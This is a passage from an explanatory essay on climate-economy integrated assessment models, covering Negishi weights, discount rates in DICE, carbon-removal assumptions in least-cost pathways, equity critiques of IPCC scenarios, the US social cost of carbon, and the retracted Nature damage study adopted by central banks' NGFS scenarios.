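If two regions have equal populations, but people in one consume $50,000 a year and people in the other $5,000, then with η at 1 an extra dollar adds ten times as much welfare in the poor region as in the rich one. The software therefore keeps moving dollars from rich to poor until incomes are equal. In RICE, the modellers had allowed only narrow channels between regions, meant for technology transfers. Zili Yang and Nordhaus reported that capital from the richest region "inundates" these channels, in a passage that Stanton quotes.

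Modellers stop this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions. Then, for each period, they calculate how much an extra dollar adds to welfare in each region, and give the region a weight equal to the inverse of that number. They run the model again with these weights fixed. In the example, the rich region gets a weight of 10 and the poor region a weight of 1. Moving a dollar from the rich region to the poor one now subtracts 1 × 10 from total weighted welfare and adds 10 × 1, so the total doesn't change. A larger transfer lowers the total, because each further dollar is worth a little less to the people who receive it and a little more to those who give it up.

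If η were 2 instead, an extra dollar would add 100 times as much welfare in the poor region, so the weights would have to favour the rich region by 100 to 1. The weights offset the extra value the formula gives to a poor person's dollar, so they favour the rich more strongly as η rises.

The weights affect more than transfers. They make a flood that costs a poor region $1 million count as much as $1 million that a rich region spends on cutting emissions, although the flood may leave people hungry. Stanton also finds a contradiction in how these models treat wealth. An extra dollar counts for less if people are richer because they live in a later period, but not if they are richer because they live in another country. Counting future dollars for less weakens the case for cutting emissions now, and counting dollars equally across countries removes a reason to care more about damage in poor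 ones.

Modellers had a practical reason for the weights. Klaus Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, conceded that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare. But they feared that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". A climate ministry that wants a carbon price can't do much with a plan to equalise world incomes. Stanton answers that foreign aid already redistributes some income, and that IAMs recommend many other policies that look politically unlikely. She also thinks it very likely that most people who use the results have never heard of the weights.

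One of her remedies is to publish results both with and without the weights. Modellers can also forbid transfers between regions and still count a poor person's loss more heavily, which separates two decisions that Negishi weights combine. Two other models, PAGE and FUND, have versions that give more weight to poor regions. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares several sets of weights in RICE and notes that researchers have studied regional weights little compared with how much they have argued about discounting. Anyone who designs an AI model to add up gains and losses across groups will also have to choose weights.

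### Pindyck, Stern and the modellers' answers

Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2013 that we learn "very little" about climate policy from these models. He called them close to useless for policy analysis because a modeller can get almost any result by choosing the inputs, and the output looks far more precise than the knowledge behind it.

Pindyck showed that some of the evidence for the damage functions was circular. Nordhaus had supported his 2008 figures with an IPCC estimate that 4 °C of warming would cost 1 to 5 per cent of output, and the IPCC had taken that estimate from a survey of IAMs. Pindyck was nearly as doubtful about the warming estimates that the models start from. Feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, multiply the direct effect of carbon dioxide by 1/(1 − f), where f is their combined strength. If doubling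 carbon dioxide caused 1.2 °C of warming on its own, an f of 0.6 would raise that to 3 °C and an f of 0.8 to 6 °C, so a modest error in f can double the estimated warming.

Pindyck saw cutting emissions as a kind of insurance against catastrophe, and thought there was a case for starting now with a modest carbon tax and adjusting it later. In place of IAMs, he suggested that economists and climate scientists agree on plausible catastrophes and rough probabilities for them, much as analysts did for nuclear war. This would be more candid than using IAMs, but the probabilities would be guesses too, and the benefits would still depend on ρ and η, as he acknowledged.

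Barrage and Nordhaus concede much of the criticism of the damage function, which they call highly uncertain. But they argue that a model doesn't have to copy the world, and that a small one can show the trade-off between consumption today and consumption later more clearly than a detailed one. This is a fair defence of using DICE as an aid to thinking, but a weaker defence of using its $66 figure in a regulation.

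Other modellers responded by rebuilding the models' components. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* describes GIVE, an open-source model with new growth and population projections and new climate, damage and discounting modules. Its central estimate at a 2 per cent discount rate is $185 a tonne, close to DICE's $176 at the same rate, but its range runs from $44 to $413. The damage estimates now rest on better research, but they are still too uncertain to give one usable figure.

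In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021, revised 2022), Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor doubt that improving the components of IAMs would be enough, because they think some faults can't be fixed. A model that maximises average welfare needs a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and nobody can write that list for the worst climate risks. They see real progress on damage functions and inequality, and think it should go further. They also name problems that IAMs could in principle handle but mostly don't, such as technology that gets cheaper because people use it. In DICE, for example, the cost of replacing fossil fuels falls by 1 per cent a year until 2050 whatever governments do, so an early push for solar power can't make later solar power cheaper.

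Stern and colleagues prefer a "guardrail" approach, which they say governments already follow. Governments first ask what it would take to avoid the most extreme damage, then check that the cost is acceptable, and set a temperature limit accordingly. This avoids putting a price on catastrophe, but somebody still has to decide what counts as extreme and how much cost is acceptable. The approach therefore moves the value judgement from an equation to a negotiation, where more people can see it. It also depends on cost estimates, which are sharply disputed. Stern and colleagues think the world can meet the Paris limits at moderate cost. In DICE-2023, the 1.5 °C limit is infeasible, partly because the modellers don't let the share of emissions that the world cuts rise by more than 12 percentage points in five years.

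Stern and colleagues also note that some plausible inputs bring IAM results close to the Paris targets. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reached the result in its title with the 2013 version of DICE. Stern and colleagues count even this support for the targets against the models, because results that shift so easily can't offer much guidance in either direction.

### What DICE-2023 changed

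The 2023 version of DICE addresses some of these complaints. Its damage coefficient is almost twice that of the 2016 version. In its new carbon cycle, oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, and policy can also cut methane and other gases, as well as carbon dioxide. Warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100 on DICE's optimal path, compared with over 3 °C in Nordhaus's 2018 estimate. Damages still rise with the square of warming, and the model still treats the world as a single region in which every country takes part in climate policy.

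Barrage and Nordhaus changed the discount rate twice. In the 2023 draft, they lowered ρ from 1.5 to 1 per cent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5, to reflect lower market interest rates. For the published version, they added adjustments for risk. They use a safe return of 2 per cent and a premium of 5 per cent for economy-wide risk, and assume that investments to cut emissions carry half of that risk. This gives a near-term rate of 2 + 0.5 × 5, or 4.5 per cent, which falls over time.

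More than half of the starting rate thus comes from assuming a value of 0.5 for what economists call the climate beta. Barrage and Nordhaus say the evidence for this value is thin. It implies that cutting emissions tends to pay off when the economy is doing well. Weitzman regarded cutting emissions as insurance, which pays off most when things go badly, and that view implies a lower beta. With a beta of zero, the near-term rate would be 2 per cent, and at a constant 2 per cent the social cost of carbon is $176 instead of $66.

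The 2.6 °C path ranks best in DICE, but that result deserves similar caution. Compared with current policies, it adds about $120 trillion to the present value of the world's consumption, while a path that stays below 2 °C adds about $107 trillion. The difference is less than 0.2 per cent of total consumption in present value. With a 2 per cent discount rate, or with a published alternative estimate that puts damage at 9 per cent of output at 3 °C, the 2 °C limit also passes the cost-benefit test.

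## How least-cost models narrow the range of futures

In a process-based IAM, the cheapest way to stay within the carbon budget depends on a discount rate, a list of available technologies and a decision to add up everyone's costs as though one person paid them all. Taking the budget from outside the model can make a process-based IAM seem more neutral than DICE, but it doesn't remove these choices.

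### What the software minimises

In a model that optimises over the whole century, the software minimises:

total cost = sum over all years of C(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

C(t) is what the world spends in year t on supplying energy and cutting emissions, and r is the discount rate. Some models maximise discounted consumption instead. Either way, power stations, vehicles and farms must meet demand in every region, and net emissions over the century must stay within the budget. Each technology also has a maximum growth rate, which prevents the model from replacing every coal plant in a single year.

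If no combination meets all the limits, the software reports that the problem is infeasible, which only means that the assumptions can't all hold together. *Transformative pathways* (Braunreiter, van Beek and colleagues, 2021) notes that feasibility in this field usually means that a model can be solved, and that this leaves out other kinds of feasibility. A model can still produce a pathway that no parliament would pass, and a growth limit can rule out something that later happens, as the rapid spread of solar power suggests.

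In the cheapest solution, the last tonne avoided has the same discounted cost in every year. If that discounted cost were lower in 2060 than in 2030, the software could lower the total cost by cutting one tonne less in 2030 and one more in 2060. The carbon price therefore rises each year at the discount rate. At 5 per cent, it doubles about every 14 years.

### Why the models postpone action

Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air will cost $300 in 50 years, and that replacing old boilers would avoid a tonne today for $60. Discounted to the present, the removal costs about $26 at a rate of 5 per cent a year and about $111 at 2 per cent. A least-cost model therefore keeps the boilers running and schedules the later removal at 5 per cent, but replaces the boilers at 2 per cent.

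This result depends on other assumptions besides the discount rate. The modeller must assume that carbon removal will be available in large amounts, and run the model as if this were certain. The carbon budget must cover the century as a whole, so that a tonne emitted in 2030 and a tonne removed in 2080 cancel out. Most of these models leave out climate damage, so the extra warming in between adds nothing to the total cost they calculate.

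Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, tested the effect in the full-sized model WITCH, using different carbon budgets, discount rates and removal technologies. The table shows two runs with a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes and two removal technologies, one that burns crops for energy and stores the carbon, and one that filters carbon dioxide from the air. "Overshoot" is the amount by which removals exceed emissions late in the century, as a share of the budget.

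| | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net-zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot of the carbon budget | 46% | 16% |

The lower rate reduces late net removals by about 300 billion tonnes. It also delays the net-zero year, because a world that cuts emissions quickly at first uses up its carbon budget more slowly and can take longer over the last and hardest cuts. A government that judges pathways only by their net-zero dates could therefore prefer the one that postpones more action.

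Assumptions about removal strongly affect how much the discount rate matters. Each percentage point increase in the discount rate raised the overshoot by 11.7 points when both technologies were available, but by only 1.6 when neither was.

Process-based IAMs generally use discount rates of 5 to 6 per cent, in line with market interest rates. Emmerling and colleagues, who include prominent modellers, recommend lower ones. They argue that strict climate limits are usually optimal in cost-benefit IAMs only at low discount rates, so it is inconsistent to adopt a strict limit and then use a high rate to plan how to meet it. The best defence of the higher rate is that investors face market rates, and a model that leaves those rates out will give wrong predictions of what investors build. A modeller could use one rate for investors and another for society, but Emmerling and colleagues report that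 in practice IAMs use a single rate for both.

*The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2020) found in two IAMs that the amount of net-negative emissions also depends largely on how modellers specify the climate target. A target for the year 2100 allows the world to exceed the limit and return below it later, while a cap on total emissions up to the net-zero year does not. Pathways with this kind of cap, for example in *Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot*, still use some carbon removal to speed up early reductions and to offset sectors where emissions are hard to eliminate.

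Models also don't have to treat carbon removal as certain. *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021), a Carbon Brief guest post by researchers, argues for faster emissions cuts when removal is uncertain.

Some IAMs optimise over the whole century, while others solve one period at a time. Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, list MESSAGEix, REMIND and WITCH in the first group and GCAM, GEM-E3 and IMAGE in the second. A step-by-step model compares the $60 boiler with this year's carbon price, rather than with removal in 2080, and replaces it if the price is above $60. The result still depends on the price path the modeller uses. If the price starts at $21 and rises by 5 per cent a year, the boiler stays for another two decades, even though the model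 takes no account of later years.

### Futures that modellers seldom run

Every SSP storyline assumes that the world economy keeps growing, though at different rates, and none describes a world where rich countries deliberately produce less. In the models, fitting that growth into a tight carbon budget requires very fast efficiency gains, very fast construction of clean power or a lot of carbon removal.

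Technology is easier to model than behaviour. Modellers can look up the price and output of a wind farm, but nobody has a reliable cost curve for giving up a second car. Scheifinger and colleagues studied 574 scenarios from the collection behind the IPCC's sixth report and classed 197 of them as relying mainly on lower energy demand. But a model can lower energy demand through better motors and insulation while people live much as before. Meat consumption is a clearer sign of behaviour change, because eating less meat is mostly a matter of habit. Of the 305 scenarios that reported it, none kept every region below a limit set slightly above the World Health Organization's recommendations.

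Modellers usually use a carbon price to represent climate policy as a whole. To reach a lower level of emissions, they add a price to a storyline, often the same price everywhere. Real governments rely more on standards, subsidies and bans, and taxes can meet resistance that the models leave out. In France in 2018, a modest tax on transport fuels set off months of protests. Carbon Brief's explainer notes that most scenarios also start from an economy with no unemployment or wasted investment. Almost any policy then appears as a cost, and if a programme hired unemployed builders to insulate homes, the models would not count the jobs as a benefit.

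The calculation also leaves out who pays for the cuts. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, a review written largely by modellers, report that the cheapest early cuts often fall in regions with low incomes and weak institutions. In theory, rich countries could pay for them. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* works out fair shares after the models have run. But the payments in such studies range from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, and governments have never agreed to transfers of that size. Without the money, the plan has poor countries doing much of the work of cutting emissions.

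### Income and energy in the IPCC's pathways

*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023; published in *Climate Policy* as Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examines 556 scenarios that limit warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C. In them, average income in 2050 is about $9,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $18,000 in South Asia, in 2010 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. No developing region except China gets above $28,000, which is less than people in developed countries earn now.

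In the scenarios, North Americans in 2050 still use six to eight times as much energy per person as people in sub-Saharan Africa, and about five times as much as people in South Asia. These figures include renewable energy, so limits on fossil fuels can't fully explain the gap. In the strictest pathways, 65 to 85 per cent of carbon removal before global net zero takes place in developing countries. Jayaraman and colleagues advise those countries not to use the scenarios as a benchmark in climate negotiations.

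*Existing climate mitigation scenarios perpetuate colonial inequalities* (Hickel and Slameršak, 2022) found a similar pattern in 172 scenarios from an earlier collection. In 2100, people in the Global North, which here includes the former Soviet Union, use an average of 119 gigajoules of energy each, and people in the Global South use 52. Only 11 scenarios bring the gap below 30 gigajoules, and even in those the North uses 40 per cent more. Scenarios with a lot of carbon removal allow the world to use more energy than scenarios with less. Most of the extra energy goes to the North, while most of the energy crops typically grow in the South.

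Energy use is an imperfect measure of how well people live, because cold countries need more heating and an electric car uses much less energy than a petrol car for the same trip. But neither difference comes close to explaining a sixfold gap in energy use between North America and sub-Saharan Africa.

Most of the $9,000 income figure comes from the storyline, which sets each region's growth before the modeller adds any climate policy. Jayaraman and colleagues write that the scenarios restrict growth in developing countries, which could mislead because it suggests that the climate limit holds incomes down. Most scenarios use SSP2, the "middle of the road" storyline, and Pachauri and colleagues reply that income inequality in SSP2 already falls about twice as fast as recent trends. That is a good answer to the charge that SSP2 is too pessimistic as a projection, but the critics mainly argue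 that a collection of "what if?" studies should include at least some futures in which poor regions catch up.

Scheifinger and colleagues tested for fairness more directly by translating five philosophical ideas of a fair distribution into numerical tests and applying them to meat, energy for housing and energy for transport. The most common pattern gave priority to the worst off, with consumption rising most in the regions that start with least. This result is compatible with the critics' finding, because a region can pass the test by growing quickly from a very low start and still use half as much energy as the rich regions in 2100.

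They also found no sign that the solving method prevents fairer results. Models that solve for the whole century at once produced a similar range of outcomes to models that solve step by step, and the storyline seemed to determine most of the distribution. Few of the underlying studies set out to examine fairness.

### Pathways without growth

Keyßer and Lenzen (2021), in *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, used a simple model of fuel, energy and emissions to compare the IPCC's pathways with "degrowth" pathways, in which economic output falls. The storylines leave out such futures. In their results, the world could stay within 1.5 °C with less technological risk if output shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, and within 2 °C if output stopped growing.

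Emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per dollar of output. To halve emissions in ten years while output grows by 2.5 per cent a year, the world must cut emissions per dollar by about 9 per cent a year. If output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, a cut of about 6 per cent a year is enough. Keyßer and Lenzen conclude that degrowth pathways depend less on huge amounts of carbon removal, on an extremely fast switch to renewables and on separating energy use from economic growth. In an article for Sydney Business Insights, they present this as a precaution, because if the world relies on those three things and they come too slowly, it will be too late to avoid the damage.

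The same sum shows that degrowth doesn't replace technology, because emissions per dollar would still have to fall by 6 per cent a year, which is very fast. A model of fuel and emissions also can't show what a shrinking economy would do to jobs, pensions or public debt, or whether voters would accept it. The missing pathways lower the technological risk that the model measures but add political and social risks that it leaves out. Keyßer and Lenzen therefore make a good case for studying these pathways, but don't show that the pathways are safer overall.

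Hickel and Slameršak combine the equity critics' call for more growth in poor countries with the degrowth researchers' call for less growth overall. They want rich countries to scale down production that does little for people's welfare, while poor countries use enough energy for a decent life. Hickel had already called for such pathways with Keyßer, Lenzen and others in *Urgent need for post-growth climate mitigation scenarios* (2021). Pachauri and colleagues now include post-growth scenarios in the research they propose, and cite early attempts to build them.

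### What is built in and what modellers chose

In *Exploring the possibility space*, Keppo, Butnar and colleagues (2021) reply to six common criticisms of integrated assessment models (IAMs), including the models' weak treatment of finance, differences between people and the spread of technologies. They object that critics treat IAMs as all alike, although the models have developed in very different directions. These differences matter when deciding what to fix, because some limits are part of a model's structure and others are settings that a team can change.

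| What keeps futures out | Where it sits | What a modeller can do |
|---|---|---|
| High discount rate | An input | Enter a lower one |
| Carbon budget for the whole century | The way the target is set | Cap emissions up to net zero |
| One carbon price worldwide | A setting for the run | Use regional prices or budgets |
| Growth everywhere | The storyline | Write a new storyline and put figures on it |
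| Perfect foresight | The structure of some models | Use a step-by-step model |
| Habits, politics and institutions | Largely missing from the equations | Add new equations, or study them outside the model |

Pachauri and colleagues say that models minimise cost by default, and that many could include limits based on fairness if a scenario required them. The evidence in most rows of the table supports this. But it is less of a defence than it may seem, because the same people often write the scenarios and run the models, and they work mainly in Europe, North America and Japan. Braunreiter and colleagues note that modellers tend to explore what they think policymakers will find relevant, so even if existing software can run a degrowth scenario, modellers may not run it if they think policymakers won't be interested.

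The last row is harder. *Climate policy models need to get real about people* (Peng, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) proposes 11 reforms to make the models account for factors like public opinion and government competence. Several leading modellers signed the proposal, so they evidently consider the gap serious.

Experts disagree about how far such repairs can go. Low, Brutschin and colleagues interviewed 39 of them for *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling* (2025). Some wanted better inputs, such as incomes by household. Others wanted to link global models to national ones and involve the people who use the results. A more sceptical group thought that equations would misrepresent matters such as land rights and competing political claims, and that global IAMs should have a smaller role alongside citizens' panels and national studies.

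The interviewees also discussed Kanitkar and colleagues' demand for pathways designed in the Global South. Modellers accepted the reasons for it but worried about what would happen if every country, city and industry calculated its own fair share. The worry is reasonable, because self-chosen shares would probably add up to more than the carbon budget. But the least-cost approach also divides the budget, by a rule that poor countries never agreed to.

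The European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change dealt with the problem outside the models. To recommend a target for 2040, it compared many IAM scenarios and then took account of the EU's large past emissions. It advised a cut of 90 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels, which was stricter than the middle of the scenario range, and called for support to other countries. Pachauri and colleagues cite this as an example of careful use. The board's judgement is visible, so people who think it was too hard or too easy on Europe can dispute it.

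## How model results changed climate policy

Model results have also influenced decisions through less open processes than the EU advisory board's. Three examples are the decisions on the temperature targets in the Paris Agreement, the price US agencies put on a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the scenarios central banks use to test how well banks would cope with climate change.

### How carbon removal came with the targets

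EU governments adopted the goal of limiting warming to 2 °C in 1996, about ten years before modellers began choosing the RCPs. The number in an RCP's name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The two candidates for the lowest pathway both came from the Dutch model IMAGE, one at 2.9 watts and one at 2.6. According to *Scenarios*, the lower one became a favourite in policy negotiations because it fitted the 2 °C goal better.

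RCP2.6 also looked fragile. It relied on burning energy crops and storing the carbon underground on such a scale that, late in the century, the world removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted. The scenario's supporters therefore had to wait while a scientific panel, which included founders of the modellers' consortium, checked whether the pathway was technically sound and whether other models could produce a pathway as low. The panel approved RCP2.6, but it was not asked to judge whether anyone would pay for the facilities or find the land.

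Climate scientists around the world then used RCP2.6 to represent successful climate policy, so anyone who used their results to study coral reefs, for example, was also assuming large-scale carbon removal.

In 2014 the IPCC reported that scenarios likely to stay below 2 °C typically relied on carbon removal. At the Paris conference a year later, small island states pressed for a stricter limit. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C, and they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. Modellers had published few 1.5 °C pathways by then, so they spent much of the next three years producing them.

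In the 2018 special report's pathways with little or no overshoot, net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached zero around 2050. All of these pathways used carbon removal, totalling 100 billion to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century, or roughly two and a half to 25 years of the world's emissions at the 2018 rate.

Several governments wrote the 2050 date, a global result from least-cost models, into national law. Britain was the first large economy to do so, in June 2019. Net zero allows a country to keep some emissions if it removes an equal amount, so a national plan needs a figure for removal. The British government's 2021 strategy included removal, as the models had, and aimed for at least 5 million tonnes a year from engineered methods by 2030, although the country had almost no plants for this at the time.

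Meeting the 1.5 °C limit now depends even more on carbon removal, because the lowest pathway still available exceeds the limit first. *New Emissions Gap Report lays out emission cuts needed* (2026), a summary by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and returns below 1.5 °C by 2100. This path requires cutting emissions by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, and increasing carbon removal.

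### Did the scenarios shape the plans?

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study how climate science and politics interact, argue that the IPCC's pathways helped create the future they described, an effect social scientists call performativity. According to *Scenarios*, which discusses this and related work, carbon removal appears in so many pathways that it starts to seem inescapable, although the technology does not exist at scale. Options that modellers model less often then look unrealistic. Governments can also adopt a strict target while cutting emissions slowly, because the pathways seem to show that removal will make up the difference.

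In 2020, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson divided climate targets since the 1980s into five phases, from general talk of stabilising the climate to specific temperatures. As the targets changed, so did modelling methods and the technologies that people expected to solve the problem, from nuclear power to carbon removal. They argue that the promise of such technologies repeatedly let politicians put off action.

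Modellers can reply that politicians set the targets and they only modelled how to meet them. The dates support them, since the EU had its 2 °C goal long before RCP2.6 existed. The island states did not get their 1.5 °C goal from models either. Modellers also had little choice about including some carbon dioxide removal. Each year of high emissions used up more of the carbon budget, and without removal many models would have produced no feasible pathway to 1.5 °C. Reporting that would have influenced policy too, perhaps by persuading governments to drop the goal.

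The reply is weaker on the amount of carbon removal. No parliament asked modellers to use a carbon budget for the whole century or a discount rate of 5 per cent, and both choices increase the amount of removal in the cheapest solution. Politicians chose the temperature target, but modellers had a large say in how much mitigation to leave until later.

It is hard to tell how much the scenarios changed what governments did. Any net-zero plan needs some carbon removal, because nobody knows how to eliminate all emissions from cattle or long-haul flights, so British officials might have written a similar target without the IPCC's pathways. The scenarios have also come true only in part, since governments and companies now expect large-scale removal but have built very little of it. The stronger criticism of the scenarios is therefore that they made removal look planned when it had only been promised.

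Policy also continues to influence the scenarios. Every few years, climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations of the future, as Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The design for the latest round, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026), followed several consultations with researchers and users. It ties the medium scenarios to current policy and the low ones to current international agreements. This makes the results useful to negotiators, but it also means that changes to those agreements can change which futures climate scientists study.

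### The official price of a tonne in the United States

US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Suppose a rule on lorries would cost $1 billion and avoid 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If that were its only benefit, the rule would fail the comparison with carbon dioxide valued at $21 a tonne and just pass at $51.

A working group of federal agencies set the first of those prices in 2010 as a common value. The group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with the same population and growth scenarios, weighted them equally and counted harm anywhere in the world. At its central discount rate of 3 per cent, a tonne emitted in 2010 cost $21. The value rises with the year of emission, so the table compares official figures for a tonne emitted in 2020.

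| Set in | Value for 2020 | Discount rate | Whose harm counts | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 | 3% | The world's | First common value |
| 2013 | $43 | 3% | The world's | New versions of the three models |
| 2017 | About $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | Mainly Americans' | New instructions from the president |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | The world's | Return to the earlier method |
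| 2023 | $190 | 2% | The world's | New models and a lower rate |

The first two values are in 2007 dollars and the last two are in 2020 dollars. Officials corrected the $43 value to $42 in 2015. That equals $51 in 2020 dollars, so the 2021 value was the corrected value adjusted for inflation.

In 2013 the officials kept their own assumptions, but the price rose by almost two-thirds because the researchers who maintained the three models had released new versions, with changes to things like sea-level rise and the carbon cycle. The 2017 cut, by contrast, came from the White House.

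President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017 and told agencies to follow general guidance from 2003, which favours counting effects on people in the United States and uses discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then published values of about $6 or $7 at 3 per cent and $1 at 7 per cent. The earlier value of about $50 also used a 3 per cent rate, so almost all of the fall to $6 or $7 came from leaving out harm to other countries. The 7 per cent rate removed most of what remained, because at that rate a $1 million loss a century from now is worth about $1,150 today.

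If every country counted only the domestic harm from its carbon dioxide emissions, each would ignore most of the damage it causes, and all of them would cut emissions too little. The United States also wants other governments to count the harm that their emissions do to Americans. In addition, the models could not separate domestic harm from foreign harm very well, because a crop failure abroad can also affect American trade and security. There is still a reasonable case for counting only domestic harm, because Americans pay for the regulation and agencies normally count only what happens to Americans.

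The 7 per cent rate is harder to defend for a problem that lasts centuries. It represents the pre-tax return on private business investment and suits a rule that would displace a factory built this year. For climate damage, it faces the same objection as Nordhaus's market rate, that somebody would have to keep the money invested for the victims.

The EPA's 2023 value used three newer estimates of damage, including one from GIVE. It also used a lower discount rate. In DICE, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the carbon price. If the effect was similar here, the lower rate roughly doubled the earlier value of $51, and the newer models roughly doubled it again. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had recommended an overhaul of this kind in January 2017, almost seven years earlier.

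Trump disbanded the working group again in January 2025, in an order that called the method politicised, poorly supported by evidence and without a basis in legislation. That May, the White House directed agencies to leave climate damage out of their cost-benefit analyses unless the law requires it. Earlier values ranged from $42 to $190, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*, a summary of a New York Times story. Pindyck's criticism of the models lends some support to the complaint about evidence, but he wanted a carbon tax, and leaving climate damage out of the analyses has the same effect as setting its price at zero.

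In February 2026 Trump went further and revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. The finding had triggered a legal duty to regulate them, as Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*. The EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its main argument concerned its powers under the Clean Air Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*, so no carbon price could have settled the dispute. Trump said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion, but the EPA's own analysis puts its costs above that, as E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports.

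The United States ends 2026 with no carbon price in general use for federal rules. The White House budget office again uses a 7 per cent discount rate as a standard assumption, according to the Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*.

### A faulty damage estimate in the central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a voluntary group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, founded in 2017. It publishes climate scenarios that supervisors use in stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses under a given scenario. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan among the users of earlier versions. A consortium of research institutes, including PIK, builds the scenarios with process-based IAMs and an economic model.

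On 17 April 2024, three other researchers at PIK, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published a study in *Nature* of the economic damage from climate change. They compared past weather with economic growth in regions within countries. They projected that world income would be 19 per cent lower around 2050 than it would have been without climate change, and 62 per cent lower in 2100 with high emissions. These losses were about three times as large as earlier estimates, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* (2025). One of *Nature*'s reviewers had found the results hard to believe, but later approved the paper.

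The NGFS adopted the study's damage function in its fifth set of scenarios that November. The estimated loss in 2050 rose from 2–5 per cent of world output to 7–15 per cent, depending on the scenario (NGFS, 2024). The old function used only average temperature, to which the new one added rainfall and swings in temperature. It also let a climate shock reduce growth for up to ten years, and these lasting effects caused most of the increase.

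World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* defends the choice as cautious. It argues that the estimate was high but not the highest in the literature, and that a stress test should examine severe outcomes. That is a good reason to pick a high estimate from among sound ones, but not to relax the checks on it. Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, asked why the network would rely on a single paper when economists had reached no agreement. The banks have an interest in lighter rules, but his question was fair.

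Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found the first error by removing one country at a time and repeating the calculation. Most countries made little difference, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100. The study's data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90 per cent in 2000, while World Bank figures for the past 40 years show no decline greater than 0.2 per cent.

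PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the mistake to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from UN reports and had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. Joining the two series created a false collapse in the data, which the statistical model partly attributed to the weather.

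Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, used the original study's public data and code to find a different problem. Kotz and colleagues had divided each country into about 20 regions on average and treated them as independent when calculating the uncertainty. But a recession usually hits a whole country at once. Schötz measured an average correlation of 0.65 between the unexplained growth of regions in the same country. For estimating an average, 20 regions with that correlation contain about as much information as one and a half independent ones. After he corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant, and the damage from high and low emissions could not be told apart until after 2100, rather than by 2049 as in the original study.

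Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. In August 2025 they released a revised analysis with corrected data, a new control for economic trends and an allowance for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. They now estimated the loss by mid-century at 17 per cent, with a likely range of 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 11 to 29 before. Hsiang objected that they had changed the study's set-up and reached nearly the same answer. PIK replied that every change responded to a point the critics had raised.

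Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still left out many strong correlations. The researchers replied that correlation weakened with distance. In Schötz's figures for the original study, this was true for regions in different countries but not for regions in the same country. Regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.66, almost the same as closer regions. Schötz's argument is therefore stronger, unless the new control for trends removed the long-distance correlation.

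*Nature* retracted the study on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepted full responsibility for the original oversight and announced that the researchers would submit a new version.

### What the network did, and when

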